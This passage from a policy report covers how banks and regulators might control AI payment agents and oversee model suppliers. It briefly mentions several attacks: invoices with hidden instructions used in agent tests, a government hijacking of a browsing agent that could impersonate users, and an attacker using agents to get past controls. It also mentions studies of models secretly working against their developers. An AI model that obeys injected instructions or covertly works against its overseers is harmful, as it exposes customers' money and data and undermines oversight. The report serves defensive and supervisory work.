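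The calculation may help US examiners apply the OCC and FDIC's new standard for formal findings. A maximum loss of £500,000 would be trivial for a bank with £2 billion of capital. If the bank cannot state the maximum loss, the examiner has a stronger argument that the agent puts the bank at material financial risk.

### Harm that the limit does not cover

The calculation assumes that someone notices the fault within two hours, which is reasonable for a sudden burst of wrong payments but not for small, regular ones. An agent that sends £2,000 a day to a false supplier would stay far below its limit and lose £730,000 in a year. The bank needs sampling, reconciliations or AI monitors to find such losses.

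A limit on payments also does not protect data. An agent that can read a million customer records might copy them in minutes without making a payment, and shutting it down would not undo the copying. The bank can limit how many records the agent reads in an hour, but the harm depends on whose records they are, and even fifty could include those of a customer hiding from a violent partner. If copying a record would do serious damage, it is safer to deny the agent access to it than to limit how many records the agent can read.

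The limit also does not cover payments that the agent wrongly refuses. If the agent holds back the wages of 3,000 people on a Friday, the bank may lose almost nothing while its customers miss their rent. The bank could set a second limit on how many payments the agent may hold before a person has to review them.

The calculation for one bank also leaves out the effect of the same failure happening at many banks at once. Suppose 40 banks run payment agents on the same model, and an update makes all the agents pay false invoices. If each bank loses £500,000, the total is £20 million, which the banks could afford. It would be more serious if all 40 shut their agents down on the same afternoon. Even though each bank had done what its supervisor asked, thousands of businesses would wait for their money and the banks would compete for the same temporary staff.

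### Recovering after the controls have failed

UK rules for this kind of disruption start from the services that customers need. Banks must identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption. A bank might decide that customers can go no more than 24 hours without making payments. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The standard applies whatever caused the failure, so it remains useful even when an attacker is better at breaking in than anyone the bank employs.

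Recovery exercises take the same approach by assuming that the break-in has succeeded. In the European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test, 109 banks had to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had damaged their core systems' databases. Most described how they would respond, and 28 also carried out a recovery test. The ECB found that the banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. The recovery tests are better evidence than the descriptions, because a plan can include a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

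AI agents could make recovery harder than in those exercises. After an ordinary crash, a bank can restore last night's copy of its records. If an agent has been entering wrong account details for nine days, last night's copy contains the errors too. If the agent makes 50,000 decisions a day, the bank would have to recheck up to 450,000 unless its records show which ones the fault affected. Skadden sensibly advises firms to test whether their existing impact tolerances would hold in failures specific to AI.

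Some industry exercises have started to include such failures. The FSB's draft describes a library of scenarios that a group of UK authorities and firms maintains for the sector. In one scenario added in 2026, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses them for theft and fraud. Restoring the payment system would not be enough, since the restored copy might contain the false accounts. The FSB also notes that there are fewer AI tools for recovering from incidents than for other security work, so attacks may speed up more than recovery does.

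Recovery is the most expensive of these designs, because a bank may need spare systems, protected copies of its data and staff who rehearse with them. The investment also helps after a cyberattack or a flood, not only after a malfunction in an AI agent, so it is easier to justify than a control that covers only AI. Recovery cannot undo the theft of data, and it may fail when many banks need help at once, for instance if their plans all depend on the same cloud company. Supervisors can look for such shared dependencies by comparing banks' plans, which no bank can do alone.

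### Testing before launch and during use

Limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, and testing can reveal mistakes before they affect customers. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that banks cannot apply standard validation techniques to AI models and should use evaluations instead, which differ from validation technically and in how firms run them. This argument fits language models and agents better than the predictive credit models that banks have validated for years. An evaluation of the payment agent might give it 1,000 invoices, including some with duplicates, changed bank details or hidden instructions, and record whom it paid and which files it opened.

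The bank should test the limits as well as the agent. A tester can instruct the agent to spend £250,000 in an hour and check that the payment system stops it at £200,000. She can also start a harmless fault without telling the operations team and time how long they take to notice. If they take five hours instead of two, the maximum loss, assuming even spending, is £1.1 million. Testing the limits requires much less knowledge of AI than assessing the model.

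In Britain, firms can do some of this work with their supervisor. The FCA's AI Lab lets them test AI systems and discuss the results with FCA staff. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join its live testing in late 2025. Mills recommends scaling up the lab so that it can assess the models and systems used in finance, focusing mainly on new designs and more capable models in regulated uses. The FCA would work with developers and researchers earlier and publish results, so it would depend less on what AI companies report about their own products.

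A payment limit makes live testing affordable. The bank in the example could begin with £5,000 an hour, which would cap the loss at £12,500 with the same detection and shutdown times. After a month without serious errors, it could raise the limit to £50,000, and later to £200,000. But criminals may ignore an agent that can pay them only £5,000 an hour and attack it once the limit rises. The bank should therefore repeat the adversarial tests at each stage and after any change to the model, its data or its tools.

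Supervised testing uses scarce specialists. The firms that volunteer are also probably more careful than those that don't, so their results could make AI in finance look safer than it is. The FCA may find it awkward to criticise a system that its own staff helped to test, so different staff should supervise the firm afterwards. Participation in the lab shows that banks find the service attractive, but not that it prevents harm. To find out whether it does, the FCA would have to compare incidents at firms that tested with it and at similar firms that launched their systems alone.

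## Who should oversee the companies that supply the models?

A bank can spend a month testing an AI agent, and a week later the supplier can change the underlying model. If the agent then misbehaves, supervisors can hold the bank responsible, but they have much less power over the supplier. The EU and the UK have begun to oversee some technology suppliers directly. Their lists of these suppliers include the largest cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

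### What a bank cannot see or change

Most banks use a frontier model by sending text to computers run by its developer or a cloud company and receiving text back. They don't get the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or most of the developer's internal test results. In February, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said firms had limited information about a model's design, changes in its performance and its update schedule. Suppliers often made changes at short notice.

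Suppose a bank has 40 uses for one model, and one person needs two working days to retest each use. Five testers would need 16 working days to retest them all. If the supplier gives ten working days' notice of an update, they will finish 25, and the other 15 will run on the updated model without having been retested. The bank could suspend those 15 uses if its staff can still do the work without them.

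Financial firms depend more on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, whose detailed results come mainly from 105 firms. Third-party systems made up 39% of the firms' AI systems but 53% of the highly material ones. For these highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts. TSB's former chief information officer was fined despite having a supplier's letter of assurance.

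An examiner at a bank can check its payment limits, fallback plan and contract with the supplier, but she cannot establish whether the developer tested an update properly or whether an intruder has tampered with the model. If she visits 30 banks that use the same model, she may read the same document from the supplier 30 times and learn little more about the model after the first visit.

### Shared suppliers

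In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. OpenAI was also the most common supplier among financial authorities, at 48%. Since 24% of authorities used no such models, OpenAI's share among those that did was about 63%. The survey closed in January 2026, so the ranking may have changed. It also counts any use, so a firm that drafts emails with an OpenAI model counts the same as one that screens payments with it, even though the first depends on the model less.

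The UK survey measures concentration differently. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest companies selling access to models accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such suppliers. For cloud and computing power, the figure was 79%. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

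Mills identifies two ways in which shared models could spread trouble. An outage, a security breach or a decline in a model's quality could simultaneously affect every firm that uses the model. Firms whose models reason alike might also withdraw credit from the same customers or sell the same assets together. A bank can prepare for an outage by keeping a backup supplier, but it can't do much about the second problem because it doesn't know what other banks' models are doing.

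Supervisors who use the same suppliers as banks may share the banks' errors, and their agreement with the banks will then look like independent confirmation. An outage could also take away the authority's tools when it most needs to know which banks are in trouble. An authority could reduce both risks by keeping a second tool from another developer, perhaps an open-weight model on its own machines. It would still be a customer of a company whose failures it may have to criticise.

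Authorities seem more alert to supplier concentration than the firms they supervise are. In the Cambridge survey, 43% of authorities named it as a risk, compared with 28% of industry respondents. The difference is not surprising, because choosing the most popular supplier may be sensible for an individual bank.

### How the EU and the UK oversee critical suppliers

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how much harm its failure would do, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. One of the authorities then leads the oversight and can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes.

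A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authorities have less power to make it follow a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the lead authority can make the refusal public, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is least credible against the most critical suppliers, because banks depend on them most heavily and such an order would do the most damage.

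The EU authorities' first list, published in November 2025, names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, along with telecoms and consulting companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that these suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents. The UK regulators can make binding rules for the suppliers and direct them to act, so they need to work through the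 banks less than the EU authorities do.

The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regime covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and the Treasury expects the number of designated companies to stay small.

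None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft both develop models and banks can use many companies' models through the two firms' cloud services. Because the designations are about resilience, regulators could more naturally use them to check whether a model on Google's cloud will stay available than whether it summarises a bakery's accounts correctly.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January for the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud providers. It welcomed the July designations but said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Mills points out that the regime is technology-neutral, so an AI developer could qualify under the existing criteria.

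There is a reasonable case for waiting. In the October survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. If people still make and carry out most decisions, losing a model for a day would slow a bank down without stopping its payments. However, the first designations under the UK regime took effect more than 18 months after its rules came into force in January 2025, so the Treasury may act too late if it waits until banks can't function without a model.

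In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal agencies examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. When the law was passed, the typical service was processing cheques. An agency that wanted to examine how a developer trained a general-purpose model would probably have to argue that training is part of the service.

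### What the FCA's perimeter leaves out

The FCA's perimeter marks which activities a firm needs FCA authorisation to carry out. These include giving people recommendations about their own investments, if the adviser does so as a business, but not normally supplying a bank with a language model.

A general-purpose chatbot can come close to giving regulated financial advice. Suppose a woman asks one whether to move her £80,000 pension, and it has her age, salary and debts from earlier conversations. A human adviser who answered her would need authorisation, and she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If she follows the chatbot's answer and loses money, she may not have that option. In research for the Mills Review, about 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and many didn't realise how limited their protection was.

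Mills recommends a review of how people use AI tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt. The FCA would then either clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or make no change. The review would cover AI companies that reach customers directly, so it would do little about a bank's dependence on its model supplier.

In the longer term, he wants the FCA to go further and consider asking for stronger powers over critical third parties, because its present ones cover only systemic problems. If an update to a shared model led 20 lenders to refuse more self-employed applicants, it could harm thousands of people without threatening the financial system. He also suggests giving the FCA direct use of digital markets and consumer law, and of a regime that lets the Treasury regulate a particular activity without requiring full authorisation.

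The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the authority was not yet asking for new powers and wanted to make full use of its existing ones. He thought society and Parliament should decide on any change to the regulatory perimeter for AI advice. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had gone further in June, signalling that increasingly capable agents would need their own regulation, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November for better governance and transparency without calling for new rules.

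### Testing before release and access to restricted models

Government bodies, mainly Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test some models before the public can use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. In one exercise, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web for its user. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone impersonate users on other websites where they had logged in, which might include their bank's.

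No bank examiner would have found this by inspecting the bank, which is a good reason to test the product itself. But these bodies mostly look for dangers to security and public safety. A bank supervisor can learn from them what attackers may soon be able to do, but not whether a model treats loan applicants fairly. Mills wants the FCA to build a closer relationship with AISI.

Access is harder to arrange when a developer restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. AISI tested the model that month, so British authorities had at least a government source of evidence. Anthropic's launch partners included no financial authority, and European regulators still had only limited access in October. There seems to be no clear public record of which financial authorities have used Mythos themselves, or when they began.

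An authority without access to a model has to rely on what others say it can do, and the banks it supervises may be in a worse position. Suppose a bank in New York and a bank in Nairobi run the same web server but different payment software, and only the New York bank can use a restricted model to search its programs for flaws. If it reports a flaw in the web server, the developers fix it for everyone. But nobody will search the Nairobi bank's payment software this way until a comparable model becomes generally available, and thieves may get access to it on the same day as the bank.

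Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called on 26 November for more international cooperation on testing models before and after release, especially with China (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Shared test results would help supervisors in Nairobi understand the threat but would not reveal the flaws in the local bank's software. The developer or an international body would have to search for those on the bank's behalf, and many banks would hesitate to send their source code abroad.

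### Evaluators inside the AI companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about a few subjects such as customer data and details of model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to supervisors' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

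METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

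OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to act as "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

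Critics pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

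| | OCC examiners at a bank | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The law lets them examine all the bank's affairs and question people under oath | None; access rests on an agreement | None; each group has its own agreement and scope |
| Right to publish | Examination reports are confidential | Can publish without approval, with narrow redactions | Can publish, with redactions; Apollo faces extra limits on what staff tell it |
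| Independence | Public officials whom the bank cannot choose or dismiss, though fees from banks fund the OCC | A nonprofit that Anthropic selected | Outside organisations that OpenAI selected |
| Ordering a remedy | Can issue findings, binding orders and fines | Can only recommend and publicise | Can only recommend and publicise |

The comparison with bank examiners is most misleading on remedies. If METR found that Anthropic had released an unsafe update, it could tell the public but could not make the company withdraw it. A bank examiner can keep her findings private because she can order the bank to act. METR is freer to publish than examiners are, and its influence depends largely on what it can say.

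Bank examiners and METR are both independent only to a degree. Resident examiners can grow too close to the people they examine, and US law makes senior ones wait a year before taking a job at the bank. METR reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive losing one company's cooperation. But it would lose its access to that company, whereas a bank cannot cut off the OCC's access.

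Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few to audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). An earlier investigation at OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face, supports this. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

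These assessments also cover too few of the subjects that matter to a financial supervisor. Apollo's work on hidden misconduct would interest any bank that runs agents, but none of the published plans focuses on how much notice banks get of an update or how quickly the supplier could restore its service.

### Financial authorities, a general AI regulator or contracts?

The first argument for direct supervision by financial authorities is that the present arrangement wastes work through duplication. If 40 banks each spend 30 working days assessing the same supplier, they use 1,200 days, and each sees only what the supplier chooses to show a customer. One authority with a legal right to inspect could learn more in 200 days and share its conclusions with all 40. Financial authorities can also see which banks depend on the supplier, and they already have staff who examine large companies.

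Few of those staff understand how a developer trains a frontier model. A financial authority would also struggle to justify controlling training, since hospitals and schools may use the same model. If each sector's supervisor made different demands, the developer might have to satisfy several sets of rules for one product. A bank might also treat a supplier's designation as official approval and do less checking of its own, although UK regulators insist that firms remain responsible.

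A general AI regulator could examine a model once for everyone and afford to hire specialists. The EU has something close to this in the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The UK has no equivalent, so Mills relies on coordination between existing regulators and suggests a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms. But a general regulator would be less likely than a financial one to notice that a small change in a model had disrupted banks' payment checks.

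Banks can oversee their suppliers through contracts, which need no new law, and the bank knows best what it uses the model for. According to Lewis Silkin, firms are negotiating for rights to audit suppliers, information about training data and model behaviour, notice of updates, and clear liability. A large bank may get some of these terms from a small supplier, but a small bank that buys from OpenAI will probably have to accept the standard contract. A right to audit is also of little use to a customer that cannot interpret what it finds.

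A contract also protects only the bank that signs it. If a supplier promises each of 40 banks priority during an outage, it cannot keep all 40 promises. Only someone who can see all the contracts would notice, which is a strong reason not to leave oversight of suppliers entirely to the banks.

It seems most practical for a general AI body to test the model and for financial authorities to supervise how the developer serves banks. This would leave training to the specialists and let the UK use a regime it already has. Regulators could require a designated developer to report serious incidents, take part in recovery exercises and give enough notice of updates. The bank with 40 uses and five testers would need 16 working days' notice instead of ten. Urgent security repairs could not wait that long, so they would need an exception, and the bank would need a way to run safely on a model it had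 not yet tested.
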